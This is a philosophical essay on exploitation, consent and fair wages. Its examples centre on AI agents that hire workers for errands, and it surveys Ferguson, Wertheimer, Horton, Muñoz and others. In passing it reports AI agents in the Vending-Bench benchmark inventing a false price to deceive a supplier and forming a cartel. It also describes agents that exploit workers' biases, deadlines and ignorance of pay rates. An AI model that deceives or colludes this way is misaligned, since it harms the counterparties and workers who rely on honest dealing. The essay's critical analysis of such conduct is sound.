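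Ferguson objects that this difference makes the wrong depend on whether the seller would have accepted more, which the buyer may not be able to know. The objection is fair when the buyer is a neighbour, but weak when the buyer is an agent that sets wages by predicting the least each person will take, since such an agent has every reason to believe that the worker would accept more. Still, the reply shows only that she may not have waived her complaint. She could still do so, and a contract could include a waiver.

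Perhaps a worker can't waive her right to fair pay, just as workers under a minimum-wage law can't agree to be paid less. On one theory, rights exist to protect people's interests, and she has an interest in fair pay. Ferguson replies that she also has an interest in getting the unfairly paid job rather than none. If her interests can't give her a right to be hired, he doesn't see how they could give her a right against a deal that is better for her than not being hired.

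This reply leaves out two things. First, her power to accept a low wage affects the wage she is offered. Suppose a fair wage is $20. If she can waive her claim to it, the agent offers $7 and she gains $1. If she can't, the firm still gains $20 by hiring her at the fair wage, and she gains $14. She is better off without the power here, though she would lose the job if the errand were worth only $15 to the firm.

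The other is that rights also depend on the burdens they place on other people. Dougherty gives the example of someone left heartbroken when the person he loves chooses a rival. The rival harms him but doesn't wrong him, because people have a strong interest in choosing their own partners. A firm likewise has a strong interest in deciding whether to hire anyone. Once it has decided to hire, its interest in paying $7 rather than $20 is much weaker. So a firm can have a duty to pay the people it hires fairly even if it has no duty to hire anyone.

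In *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, Steel and Wendler (2022) argue that nobody has a right to join a clinical trial, but people have a right not to be turned away for inappropriate reasons. Researchers may require scans and blood tests, even of patients with no other treatment, but may not require participants to wash the researchers' cars at weekends. If that is right, a threat to refuse someone can be impermissible even when there is no duty to accept her, and coercion covers more cases than Ferguson allows. Whether it is inappropriate to turn a worker away because she won't work for $7 depends on whether $7 is unfair. Unfairness would then help explain why her consent is invalid, rather than mattering only after something else has invalidated it.

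Ordinary usage gives Ferguson's opponents some support. In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked about 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate simple sales of mugs. Unequal gains and monopoly power each made a sale seem more exploitative, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Neither effect required deception. But people can call a deal exploitative without thinking it wrong when both sides have validly agreed to it, so the survey doesn't refute Ferguson's argument.

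Ferguson seems right that unfair terms don't automatically wrong someone who has knowingly chosen them, as the photographer in his example did. The argument is less convincing for the woman with no other work, since a rule she can waive does little to protect her if she has to waive it to be hired. Even on Ferguson's view, her consent covers only her own claims. If the agent's offers push down other workers' wages, those workers haven't consented to that.

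### Undue inducement, or paying too much

People who worry about exploitation usually want to raise the woman's pay. Research ethicists have the opposite worry, called undue inducement, that a payment can be so attractive that it undermines consent. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this worry. Money might distort people's view of the risks, tempt them to hide a medical condition that would exclude them, or be so hard to resist that they join a trial against their own strong wishes.

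The distortion version has done badly in experiments. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, offered American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects. The higher offer did bias the information they chose, as 88.7% of those offered $30 picked a video encouraging them to eat insects over a discouraging one, compared with 81.2% of those offered $3. After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and then state again the lowest payment they would accept. By this measure, about a fifth of all choices were mistakes at $3, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

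Ambuehl then corrected for the chance that the videos and the first offer had skewed those later prices. After the correction, higher pay increased losses as well as gains, but the results still gave no reason to allow the deal at $3 and forbid it at $30. The participants were students deciding whether to eat a cricket, so the result may not apply to someone facing eviction.

Al and colleagues accept that distorted risk perception is a poor reason to limit payments. They worry about someone who, say, deeply distrusts the researchers but enrols because she can't turn down the money. They suggest capping incentives at 100 euros until there is better evidence, and using regret and dropout rates as rough signs that people joined against their will.

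The two worries can rule out every possible payment. Fair pay depends largely on the burden of taking part, while whether pay is irresistible depends on how badly a person needs money. Suppose a day of tests fairly earns €200 and a volunteer who is behind on her rent can't resist anything above €50. Every payment is then unfair, irresistible or both. Różyńska (2022), in *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants*, requires payment to avoid both faults, which may be impossible for the poorest volunteers.

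Al and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the cap only to incentives, meaning money beyond compensation for participants' expenses, time and inconvenience. They argue that nobody has a claim to an incentive, so withholding it exploits no one. This protects fair compensation, but the volunteer will find €200 just as hard to refuse whatever the researchers call it. Cutting her pay would give her less money without reducing her need. It seems better to pay her fairly and separately find out whether she has strong objections to the trial.

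Concern about undue inducement gives even less reason to keep the pay for the errand at $7. Al and colleagues want a higher standard of voluntariness for research than for ordinary work because research often intervenes in people's bodies. They accept that some people go to the office reluctantly.

### When the offer comes from a machine

Consent can be invalid even if the AI agent seeking it does not intend to manipulate anyone. In another of Dougherty's cases, a man knows that he will lose control and smash someone's glasses unless that person agrees to be pinched. He warns the victim out of concern, but the victim's consent to the pinch is still invalid.

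Someone who agrees to fetch a package without knowing that the client is a machine has usually still given valid consent, since the work and the pay are the same. Her mistake matters if she agreed partly because of who she thought the client was. For example, she might carry a parcel for $7 because she thinks she is helping an elderly neighbour. If an AI agent posed as that neighbour, it obtained a favour by fraud, and her consent is invalid.

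Personalized offers that workers can't compare are harder to classify. A worker who gets $15 for a job that pays others $32.50 knows her own terms, and she has validly agreed to do the work if the agent hasn't lied about what others earn. But it is doubtful that she has waived a claim to fairer pay, because she has no way of knowing that she might have one. Secrecy therefore weakens Ferguson's second step even when her agreement to do the work is valid. If she asks whether this is the usual rate and the agent falsely says yes, the lie may invalidate her consent altogether.

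An agent can also wait indefinitely, while a worker with rent due cannot. This gives the agent a bargaining advantage, but waiting isn't a threat, and a worker who holds out for a day and then accepts can still consent validly. Sending her forty messages in an evening is different, because she may agree just to make them stop. An agent that can wait also has one less excuse for rushing people. Ferguson notes that a university may have good financial or legal reasons to demand a quick answer from a job candidate. An agent that could wait until morning but gives a worker ninety seconds probably has no such reason. If the deadline keeps her from thinking the offer through, her consent is invalid.

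An AI agent can time an offer for when a worker is likely to misjudge it or for when she needs the money. *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law* (Brenncke, 2023) discusses online designs that exploit people's behavioural biases. An agent that contacts a worker at 2 a.m. because tired people misjudge how long a job will take does something similar, which undermines her consent. An agent that contacts her the day before her rent is due may instead rely on her judging her situation correctly. If she has time to think and would give the same answer after a night's sleep, her consent to the work is valid, and her complaint is about the wage.

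## Whether mutual benefit makes it acceptable

Even if the woman validly agreed to run the errand, she may still have a complaint about the $7. The firm can reply that she is a dollar better off than if it had never contacted her. Nobody would have accused the firm of anything if it had left her alone, so it's hard to see how it treated her worse by making her slightly better off.

### The non-worseness claim

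Philosophers call the principle behind this reply the non-worseness claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than not dealing with her if four conditions hold:

1. One has a right not to deal with her at all.
2. The deal benefits both sides.
3. Both sides consent.
4. The deal has no bad effects on anyone else.

Wertheimer formulated the claim, although he doubted it, and the philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used it to defend sweatshops and price gouging. Suppose that after a hurricane one man drives into town and sells generators at three times their cost, while another stays at home. The seller makes his customers better off, while the other man does nothing for them. If the seller still behaved worse, the reason isn't his effect on his customers, and persuading him to stay at home wouldn't have protected them.

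Sweatshops raise the same puzzle. At Chentex, a Nicaraguan garment factory that Robert Ross described in 2004, workers earned 30 to 40 cents an hour. Garment workers' pay could still be two or three times the country's average income, and people competed for the jobs. A clothing company that never hires anyone in Nicaragua gives these workers nothing, yet attracts no protests.

The claim doesn't cover someone who rescues a drowning swimmer, because the rescuer has no right to leave. An agent that makes one errand offer may satisfy the fourth condition, but thousands of agents that push down wages across a city probably don't. The claim also only compares two acts, so the man who sells the generators may be less blameworthy than people think, or the man who stays at home may be more blameworthy than they think.

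### Comparing the deal with a fair one

A simplified version of the errand makes the replies easier to test. Suppose a deal creates ten points of surplus, and that an even split is fair. (How to measure fairness is a separate problem.)

| Option | Firm's gain | Woman's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Unfair deal | 9 | 1 |
| Fair deal | 5 | 5 |

One reply to the non-worseness claim is that it uses the wrong baseline. The firm could have offered the fair deal and still gained, so the unfair deal left the woman 4 points worse off than the fair deal would have. Wertheimer measured benefit against no deal because he assumed a right not to deal, though he admitted this assumption was sometimes questionable. The Justice Everywhere blog post *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues that a victim's benefit and consent don't defeat her claim to redress.

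The fair baseline explains what she could be owed, but it doesn't show that the unfair deal is worse than no deal. A firm that walks away leaves her 5 points short of the fair deal, while the exploiter leaves her 4 short. If her shortfall were all that mattered, walking away would be the greater wrong. Anyone who makes this reply must therefore explain why she can demand fair terms from a firm that hires her but not from one that ignores her.

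In his work on clinical trials in poor countries, Erik Malmqvist argues that exploiting people can be worse than neglecting them when the exploiter takes advantage of unjust background conditions. A company that stays away does nothing for the victims of an injustice, but it doesn't make money from their situation either.

Profiting from an injustice can't be the whole explanation, because it is often innocent, as when a college hires Wertheimer's unjustly fired lawyer at an ordinary salary. In Zwolinski's example, a woman strands herself in the desert through poor planning, and a rescuer demands her entire net worth. He exploits her even though no injustice put her there, and in both cases whether the deal is exploitative depends on the price.

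### Duties that apply only if one deals

A more promising reply is that the duty to deal fairly is conditional. Nobody has to make a promise, but anyone who makes one has to keep it. Likewise, a firm may have no duty to hire the woman but still have to pay her fairly if it does. Kates (2022) defends such a duty in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, arguing that sweatshop owners must pay a non-exploitative wage even though the employment relationship is optional.

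In a case devised by Joe Horton, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one by holding open a small gap, or both by holding open a larger one, and either will crush your arms. Muñoz argues in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* that you may keep your arms and save nobody, but that it would be wrong to save only one. Horton holds that if you are willing to lose your arms, you must save both. On both views, saving only one is wrong, even though that child would be far better off than if you had done nothing and the other would be no worse off.

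But the analogy is imperfect, because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from you, while the firm would lose 4 points by moving from the unfair deal to the fair one. The firm can say it has an interest in keeping those points, just as you have an interest in keeping your arms. The case of the children therefore shows only that a conditional duty is coherent. Muñoz accepts that something must explain why people aren't free to enrich themselves in this way, but doesn't claim to have found the explanation.

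In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) defends what he calls the "Reasonable View", that employment can be wrongfully exploitative even when it is consensual and mutually beneficial, but that the consent and benefit may also be reasons for outsiders not to prevent it. In his example, an owner pays an employee too little to meet his basic needs, although she could pay him more and still make a profit. He has no better option, and would have none if her business didn't exist. On Faraci's view, one can condemn the owner without closing her business.

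According to *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation* (2020), one of Faraci's central aims is to show that nobody can defend the non-worseness claim on theory-neutral grounds. Faraci seems to be right. The claim is compelling if all that matters morally about a deal is how it affects people's welfare and whether they consented to it. Someone who thinks fairness also matters has no reason to accept it. The generator example doesn't refute them, but it does show that they have to explain why fairness matters when insisting on it could leave the weaker party with nothing.

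Faraci's position is about outsiders, so it doesn't excuse a company that builds an AI agent. A company that leaves its agent free to offer unfair terms helps to make those offers.

### The paradox of exploitation

Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, describes a conflict between three claims: some deals, such as sweatshop contracts, are consensual and benefit both sides; some of these deals are impermissible; and a deal that is consensual and benefits both sides can't be impermissible. Ferguson considers the third claim the obvious one to revise, since one can call a deal better than nothing without calling it permissible.

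He later showed that even this more modest position leads to trouble. The later version of the paradox consists of four claims, each of which sounds reasonable:

- **Necessary fairness:** a deal is permissible only if it is fair.
- **Non-worseness:** a consensual deal that benefits both sides is morally better than no deal.
- **Betterness of permissibility:** a permissible act is always morally better than an impermissible one.
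- **Optionality:** people don't ordinarily have to make a deal just because it would benefit both sides.

These principles conflict when applied to the three options in the table. By necessary fairness, the unfair deal is impermissible. By non-worseness, it is better than making no deal. If making no deal were permissible, it would be better than the unfair deal by betterness of permissibility, which contradicts non-worseness. So making no deal must also be impermissible, and the firm has to hire the woman, which contradicts optionality.

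Rejecting any of the four claims creates a problem. Without optionality, people who have nothing to do with a sweatshop behave worse than its owner. Rejecting necessary fairness on the grounds that only people's welfare counts, and that fairness matters only as far as they care about it, would approve almost any deal that leaves very poor people slightly better off, because they can rarely afford to turn down money for the sake of fairness. Ferguson also wants to keep betterness of permissibility. He thinks that without it, either right action is disconnected from what makes the world better, or morality forbids acts that would promote what the prohibition is meant to protect.

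He therefore weakens non-worseness. He says that if some consensual and mutually beneficial deals are possible, at least one of them must be better than no deal, but not all of them need to be. A fair deal can then rank above no deal, and an unfair deal below it.

This solution works only if there is always a fair deal among the mutually beneficial ones. Ferguson argues that there is, because exploitation concerns how to divide the surplus, so a fair price must lie between the two sides' reservation prices. If a buyer would pay up to $2.50 for an apple and the seller would accept anything above $1, the fair price is somewhere in between. A thief who offers to sell a car back to its owner is an exception, since the fair price is zero. But the thief has to return the car anyway, so optionality doesn't apply.

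On this view, whether a $7 wage is acceptable depends on what else the firm could have paid. If the errand were worth only $8 to the firm, the surplus would be $2, and $7 would split it evenly. If the errand is worth $40, paying the same woman $7 is worse than not hiring her. This is plausible, because the firm could then easily have paid her more.

It also creates a loophole for firms that use agents. Suppose the firm values the errand at $40 but tells the agent never to pay more than $7. The agent can't offer a fair wage, so the $7 deal may look like the best one possible. But the firm could have set a higher limit, so a fair assessment has to consider the firm's options as well as the agent's.

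The most questionable part of Ferguson's solution is that, because of how the firm behaves, it ranks leaving the woman with nothing above leaving her with a dollar, even though she would prefer the dollar. In his later work, Ferguson says he thinks many philosophers who expect the paradox argument to fail would reject the step from "this benefits her" to "this is morally better". They could accept that the deal helps her and still deny that this makes it morally better.

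### Whether walking away is wrong

Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, keeps the idea that exploiting someone can be better than leaving him alone, but denies that leaving him alone is always permissible. In his main example, as Muñoz retells it, Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his eyesight. You offer him the money for 100 days' work in your sweatshop, 16 hours a day with no breaks. Bob would gladly accept. Making the offer seems wrong and keeping your $1,000 seems permissible, yet it doesn't seem that you ought to keep the money rather than make the offer.

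Horton's solution is that keeping the money is wrong too. Bob's labour is worth far more than $1,000 to you, so you could shorten his hours and improve his conditions until you only broke even. Bob would then keep his sight, and you would lose no money. Horton holds that we must spare someone a significant harm if doing so leaves nobody worse off and violates no moral constraint. The equivalent in the simplified errand is a fourth option, in which the firm gains 0 and the woman gains 10.

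The principle is convincing when someone's eyesight is at stake. It has much less bearing on the errand, because missing an afternoon's pay is usually not a significant harm. It could be if she is about to lose her home, but the firm would have to know that, and could help only some of the people in her position.

Muñoz instead objects that a break-even deal isn't always available. He gives the example of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, many of whom work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they can't find a new employer within two weeks of quitting. The government may not know which policy would let it break even, and might not be able to pass one. Horton could reply that exploitation isn't wrong when no such deal exists. But if your only options were to keep your $1,000, give it to Bob or send him to the sweatshop, you would still profit from his desperation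 by sending him.

In an emergency, walking away can be much worse than exploitation. Ferguson discusses Nicholas Vrousalis's case of a man who finds someone in a pit and can save her without giving anything up. Demanding an exploitative price for the rescue is wrong, but leaving her to die is plausibly worse. The rule "deal fairly or not at all" would permit an agent that sells medicine or arranges rescues to refuse to help, which is the worse act. Such an agent needs a duty to help as well as a limit on what it may charge.

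### Why a single ranking isn't enough

Muñoz thinks the exploitation problem looks so hard because of a natural picture of morality. In this picture, options are ranked from worst to best, and those above a certain point are permissible while those below it are wrong. So if making no deal is permissible and the unfair deal is at least as good, the unfair deal must be permissible too.

His alternative assesses each option by the strength of the moral reasons for it and by what he calls prerogatives, which can justify choosing an option without making it morally better. For example, people have a prerogative not to make sacrifices. On his view, an option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the option's own reasons and prerogatives combined.

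Suppose the moral reasons for each option in the table match the woman's gain, so that they are 0 for no deal, 1 for the unfair deal and 5 for the fair deal. Suppose also that the firm's freedom to mind its own business gives no deal a prerogative worth 6, and that no prerogative protects underpaying her. No deal then has a total of 6, which the fair deal's 5 doesn't outweigh, so the firm may walk away. The unfair deal has a total of only 1, so it is wrong, even though there is more moral reason to choose it than to choose no deal. (The sizes are invented, but any prerogative of at least 5 would give the same result.)

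If the fair deal becomes impossible, the unfair deal becomes permissible because nothing outweighs it any longer. A single fixed ranking can't reproduce both results. To forbid the unfair deal while allowing the agent to make no deal, it has to rank making no deal above the unfair deal. That order stays the same when those are the only two options, so an agent that follows the ranking will leave the woman with nothing.

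An engineer might try to avoid this by subtracting a penalty from the agent's score for unfair deals. With a penalty of 5, the unfair deal scores 4, the fair deal scores 5 and no deal scores 0. The agent then chooses the fair deal when it can and the unfair deal when the only alternative is no deal, which looks like the right behaviour in this case. But the penalty doesn't forbid unfair deals, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. If the firm stood to gain 20 from an unfair deal and 10 from a fair one, the agent would choose the unfair deal, which would score 15 after the penalty.

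### What a maximizer does when unfair deals are forbidden

An agent that cares only about the firm's gain will choose the unfair deal, because it earns the firm 9 points and the fair deal earns it 5. If the agent's designer forbids the unfair deal and nothing else changes, the agent will choose the fair one, because the firm still gets 5 points rather than 0. The rule has worked, because the woman gets 5 points instead of 1.

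The rule fails when the agent has a better option than the fair deal. Suppose it has time for only one deal and could earn the firm 6 points elsewhere. It would accept the unfair deal, which earns the firm 9, but not the fair deal, which earns 5. So it makes its deal elsewhere, and the woman gets 0 points instead of the 1 she would have gotten from the unfair deal. *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory* (Wenner and Gray, 2026) uses Wertheimer's term "diversion effects" for such losses.

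The woman gains from the rule on average if there is more than a one in five chance that the agent still hires her, now on fair terms. For the original errand, with a fair wage of $20, she would gain $14 instead of $1, so the chance only has to exceed one in fourteen. The more of the surplus an agent would otherwise take, the less she risks when its designer forbids unfair deals. If the agent predicted her reservation wage perfectly and paid exactly $6, she would gain nothing, and the non-worseness claim wouldn't apply.

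This weakens the claim as a defence of optimizing systems, because it assumes a benefit that those systems are rewarded for shrinking toward zero. The claim is still strong when people gain a great deal even from unfair terms. The hiker who pays $1,000 for water survives, but she could die if the seller leaves because he isn't allowed to charge that much.

Part of the problem also comes from holding the fair terms fixed. If the firm can earn 6 points elsewhere, hiring the woman adds only 4 to the total. Splitting those 4 evenly would give her 2 and leave the firm with 8, so an agent that recalculated the fair terms this way would have no reason to walk away. But the woman would get 2 points rather than 5, and the firm could lower her share further by exaggerating its alternatives. Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same in Vending-Bench when it invented a lower price to get a better one from a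 supplier.

Jeremy Snyder proposes a similar compromise for sweatshops. As Wenner and Gray describe his view, employers should pay as close to a living wage as they can while still having an incentive to hire in poor countries. This rule protects jobs, but the less an employer needs the workers, the less it has to pay them.

### Taking injustice as given

All these arguments are about what the firm may offer a woman who has no other work. Wenner and Gray object to starting from her situation. They call this approach "static non-ideal theory" because philosophers who use it recognize that the world is unjust but treat the injustice as fixed. Wenner and Gray think this often helps preserve the injustice, whichever side of the debate the philosophers take.

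Their main argument is that powerful companies engage in "stage setting", meaning that they help create the conditions that make their offers look generous. When China proposed stronger protections for workers, American business groups warned that the reforms would be "prohibitively expensive", and the final law was weaker. The pharmaceutical industry pushed for international patent rules that raised the cost of medicines in many poorer countries, where access to healthcare is one of the main reasons people join clinical trials. Profits from cheap labour or cheap research can pay for more lobbying, which keeps workers' and trial participants' alternatives poor.

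A tow-truck driver usually has nothing to do with why a customer is stuck. Wenner and Gray think philosophers have relied too heavily on cases like this and applied the assumptions behind them to multinational companies. If a company has helped to remove a worker's alternatives, the fact that she is better off than she would be with no job is little evidence of how the company has treated her.

The usual answer is that people still have to decide how to act while the injustice lasts. Zwolinski says that his work on sweatshops concerns what to do "in the meantime". Joseph Millum adds that individuals can do little about unjust institutions on their own. He also argues that any duty to reform them exists whether or not one deals with a particular victim, so it doesn't settle the terms of that deal.

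This answer works for a small firm that needs one package fetched. The firm didn't create the woman's unemployment and can't end it right away, but it still has to choose a wage. The answer is much weaker for a large hiring platform. Suppose the woman used to earn $20 for two hours' work close to home, until the platform drove her employer out of business. It now offers her $7 for an errand that takes just as long and costs her $4 in bus fare. She is a dollar better off, by her own estimate, than if she stayed at home, but $17 worse off than she was in her old job.

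Wenner and Gray recognize that some people have little power to change anything, such as sweatshop managers working under contracts that larger companies dictate. They think the part these people play in sustaining the injustice should still count, but that one can weigh it against how much these people would have to sacrifice and how much the victims of the injustice would lose.

An AI agent can also worsen the other side's alternatives itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with its cartel in Vending-Bench. If the agent then checks only whether the other side gains from a deal, it will approve offers to people whose alternatives it has already made worse. It would need to compare the deal with the position those people would have been in if the agent and its principal had left their alternatives alone.

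## How to tell whether terms are unfair

Whether the woman has a complaint about her $7 depends on what a fair wage would have been. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide this and disagree even about simple cases. Some compare what the two sides gain. Others ask what the job usually pays, what the weaker party needs, or how she came to have so few options. One account of exploitation does not use the idea of fairness.

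### Splitting the surplus

To tell whether terms are unfair, it makes more sense to compare what each side gains than to compare the values of the goods they exchange. Aristotle thought that a just exchange keeps those values in proportion, but it is unclear what ratio he would have considered proportional for, say, shoes and a house. A more basic problem is that people trade because they value the same thing differently, so both can get more than they give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sale of an old television.

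An even split of the surplus sets the wage halfway between v, what the task is worth to the firm, and r, the worker's reservation wage:

(v + r) / 2

If the work is worth $40 to the firm (v) and the lowest wage the worker would accept is $6 (r), the fair wage is $23, and each side gains $17. At a wage of $7, the firm gets $33 of the $34 surplus, or 97%.

The equal-gains standard gives a badly wrong answer in the case of the hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that she values staying alive at $1 million and that the water is worth almost nothing to the seller. She then gets about 99.9% of the surplus, so by this standard she is exploiting the seller. A fair price would be about $500,000, and it would be even higher if she stood to lose more without the water. Few current theories of exploitation rely on equal gains, largely because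 of cases like this.

Bargaining theory has a more refined version, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Let f(w) be the firm's gain in utility from a deal at wage w, compared with no deal, and let g(w) be the woman's. Nash's solution is the wage that maximizes

f(w) × g(w)

If every dollar matters equally to both sides, the product of their gains is (40 − w)(w − 6), which is largest at $23, the even split again. Nash proved that his solution is the only one that satisfies four conditions: no other deal would be better for both sides, measuring one side's utility on a different scale doesn't change the outcome, two parties in identical positions gain equally, and removing deals that wouldn't have been chosen doesn't change the outcome either.

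The two standards give different results when the first few dollars matter most to the woman. Suppose her utility grows with the square root of her gain, so four times the money is worth only twice as much to her. The product is then (40 − w) × √(w − 6), which is largest at w = $17.33. She gets a third of the surplus instead of half because she has more to fear from losing the deal.

The philosopher Brian Barry defended Nash's solution by imagining that the two sides hire an arbitrator. Neither would accept one who was likely to give it less than it could get by bargaining directly, so an arbitrator acceptable to both would have to come close to Nash's solution. This gives us good reason to think that rational bargainers would agree to the solution, but little reason to think it fair, because the woman's lack of options hurts her in direct bargaining.

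Both standards also take the starting position as given. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a burglar empties a traveller's hotel room, and she has to sell her phone at once. With time she might get $1,000 for it, but she would now take $100, and the only buyer she can find would pay at most $200. The even split is $150, which seems unfair because the burglary lowered the price she would accept.

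To apply an even split, an agent would have to know the woman's reservation wage, which it would also need to exploit her. It would also have to know what the errand is worth to the firm. If the firm told its agent that the errand was worth $30 instead of $40, her fair wage would fall from $23 to $18.

### What a competitive market would pay

An older tradition compares the price with what other people pay. Aquinas seems to have identified the just price of a thing with its prevailing market price, and John Locke did so explicitly in *Venditio* (1695). Locke thought that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 just because he has to pay it. But he thought a merchant may sell corn for much more in Dunkirk, which is close to famine, than in Ostend, provided that people in Dunkirk can afford it. If the merchant sold cheaply there, speculators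 would buy the corn and resell it at the higher price. And merchants who couldn't make up in good markets what they lost in bad ones would soon stop trading.

Locke's rule therefore allows a price to change with general scarcity but not with one buyer's distress. An agent could pay every courier less in a slow week, but it couldn't pay one courier less because her rent is due.

Wertheimer similarly proposed that the fair price is what a good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market without undue pressure or unequal information. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* gives the example of a driver stuck in a snowstorm who would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow. The only rescuer there would accept 50 but plans to ask for 100. Then a second rescuer arrives, and competition brings the price down to 50. On Wertheimer's account, 50 is the fair price even when there is only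 one rescuer, whereas splitting the gain evenly would set the price at 75.

This works much better in the hiker's case. A fair price for her water would be roughly what a bottle costs in town plus the cost of getting it into the desert, no matter how much she values her life.

But competition can also produce very low wages. Suppose 100 firms each have an errand worth $40 to them, and 150 people nearby would each do one for $6. Fifty people would be left without work, and any of them would undercut a worker who asked for more, so the wage would fall to about $6. If only 80 people were available, firms would outbid one another until the wage was close to $40. It is hard to believe that paying $6 is fair in the first case and exploitative in the second, when the work is the same.

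Richard thinks this matters for sweatshops, because most alleged wage exploitation happens in competitive markets. On Wertheimer's account, an employer who could afford to pay more but didn't would lose workers to a rival, so a worker who gets the equilibrium wage already has the fairest wage available. But Richard argues that a fairer wage can exist even when a labour market is in equilibrium, and that high transaction costs keep workers from getting it.

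We can't use the hypothetical market to work out which advantages are just, because we have to know that before we can construct it. If 150 people with no other income are under undue pressure, the market has to leave that pressure out, but someone must first decide which pressures are undue. A woman who has forgotten her lunch will pay more than usual for a sandwich, and there is nothing unfair about that. It seems less fair if somebody stole her lunch, and plainly unfair to charge a drowning swimmer $100,000 for a rescue. Unequal information raises the same difficulty, since professors and doctors make an honest living from knowing more than the people who pay them.

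In *Structural Exploitation*, Zwolinski (2011) says critics have made too much of Wertheimer's idea. Wertheimer offered it only for "a certain range of cases", and he can't have meant the perfect competition of economics textbooks, where profits are zero, because then any profit would be evidence of exploitation. On this modest reading, the natural comparison for the errand is the going rate for similar errands, which is often easy to look up. Personalized pay could make that harder, because if agents set every worker's wage separately, there may be no going rate.

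### What the weaker party needs

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder start from the weaker party's basic needs. They think another person's unmet needs give us a reason to help, but an exploiter treats those needs as a chance to make money. They consider a deal fair when both sides gain enough to meet their basic needs.

No single errand can pay enough to live on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who buys one apple from a stall. He surely doesn't have to pay enough to support the seller for a year, and even the price that would support her for a day depends on how many other apples she sells. For wages, one can instead calculate what a full-time worker needs per hour. If that is $7, a two-hour errand with a $4 bus fare should pay at least $18. But a woman who finds only one errand a week still can't live on $18, so the calculation doesn't guarantee her a living,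 which is what made the idea of basing pay on need attractive.

Meeting needs is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Two very poor people can trade fairly although neither can meet the other's needs, and a rich man can sell his yacht for an unfairly low price and still have everything he needs. If the hiker is rich, buying the water for $1,000 meets her most urgent need without affecting her others, so the sale would seem to pass a test based on needs. The $18 floor would also stay the same if the errand were worth $400 to the firm. Needs seem more useful for deciding which unfair deals are most urgent to stop.

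Another objection concerns people who get themselves into trouble. Ferguson argues that "come-what-may" duties to go easy on a disadvantaged person, whatever caused the disadvantage, create moral hazard. If sellers may never charge a stranded hiker extra, hikers have less reason to carry water, and the sellers bear part of the cost. This is a fair worry about rescues, but it has much less force against an $18 minimum for an errand, since hardly anyone would choose poverty to get it.

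### Whether an injustice explains the price

Hillel Steiner's test for unfair terms depends on how the weaker party's options became so poor. According to Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften's *Hillel Steiner*, applying the test means working out what the price would have been if nobody had earlier restricted certain freedoms of the exploited person or of a third party. Third parties are included because they might have made a better offer. For example, if a city unjustly shut down a business that would have hired the exploited person, the calculation includes the wage that business would have offered.

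Suppose an injustice kept her from a nearby job that paid $20 for the same two hours. Without the injustice, she would have needed at least $24 to take the errand, so $7 is exploitative. But if she is out of work because of an ordinary downturn, $7 passes Steiner's test, no matter how much more the firm could have paid.

Many philosophers find this test too permissive, since the rescuer who demands the entire net worth of Zwolinski's careless traveller would not count as exploiting her. Defenders of the test can reply by broadening what counts as injustice. If justice requires the rescuer to help anyone in danger, then threatening to leave her there is itself unjust. Or they can accept that someone who causes her own misfortune isn't exploited, and cite moral hazard in support. Olsaretti's distinction between what people are responsible for and what consequences they should bear allows a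 compromise in which a careless traveller might fairly pay more than an unlucky one, but not her entire net worth.

Under John Roemer's test, a group is exploited if two conditions hold. First, if the group left society with its members' equal shares of society's property, it would be better off and everyone else would be worse off. Second, if the group left with only what it now owns, everyone else would still be worse off.

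*Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis 2013) adapts a case of Roemer's in which two people each own land that supports them decently without any work. One plot is much more productive when farmed. Its owner offers the other person a job there, and the worker ends up slightly better off while the owner lives very well and does nothing. To use invented numbers, each gets 10 baskets of food without working, and under the deal the worker gets 20 and the owner 80. If the worker could farm half of the better plot for himself, he might have 50. By Roemer's test, he is exploited, even though nobody forced him to take the job and he would have been comfortable without it.

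Roemer distinguishes kinds of exploitation by what a group would take with it if it left. Medieval serfs would have done better leaving with just their own labour and land, so he called their condition feudal exploitation. In capitalist exploitation, the group would do better leaving with an equal share of the property that people can transfer to one another. In socialist exploitation, that share would also have to include skills and talents. These distinctions help in arguments about economic systems because they show which inequality each side objects to, but we can't use them to work out a fair wage for an errand.

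The test also counts some cases as exploitation that don't look like it. Jon Elster imagined a puritan group that works hard only because it enjoys the sight of a lazy group it believes to be damned. The lazy group is so put off by the puritans' grim lives that it works less than it otherwise would. If the groups separated, the lazy group would be better off and the puritans worse off, yet the puritans don't seem to exploit the lazy group. Roemer tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the exploiting group dominate the other, but admitted that he had no clear account of dominance.

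### Exploitation as domination

Vrousalis bases his account of exploitation on domination. On his view, one party exploits another if, within a systematic relationship, it uses the other's vulnerability to gain a net benefit, even if the terms are fair. A person is vulnerable in this sense if she needs something to flourish and can get it only from the other party, who is free to withhold it.

Vrousalis's main example is a man in a pit whom a passer-by will pull out only if he pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis adds that the man may be there through no injustice. He may have turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits, or the pit may be a giant ice-cream cone and he ate his way to the bottom. The offer is still exploitative, which counts against tests that require a prior injustice.

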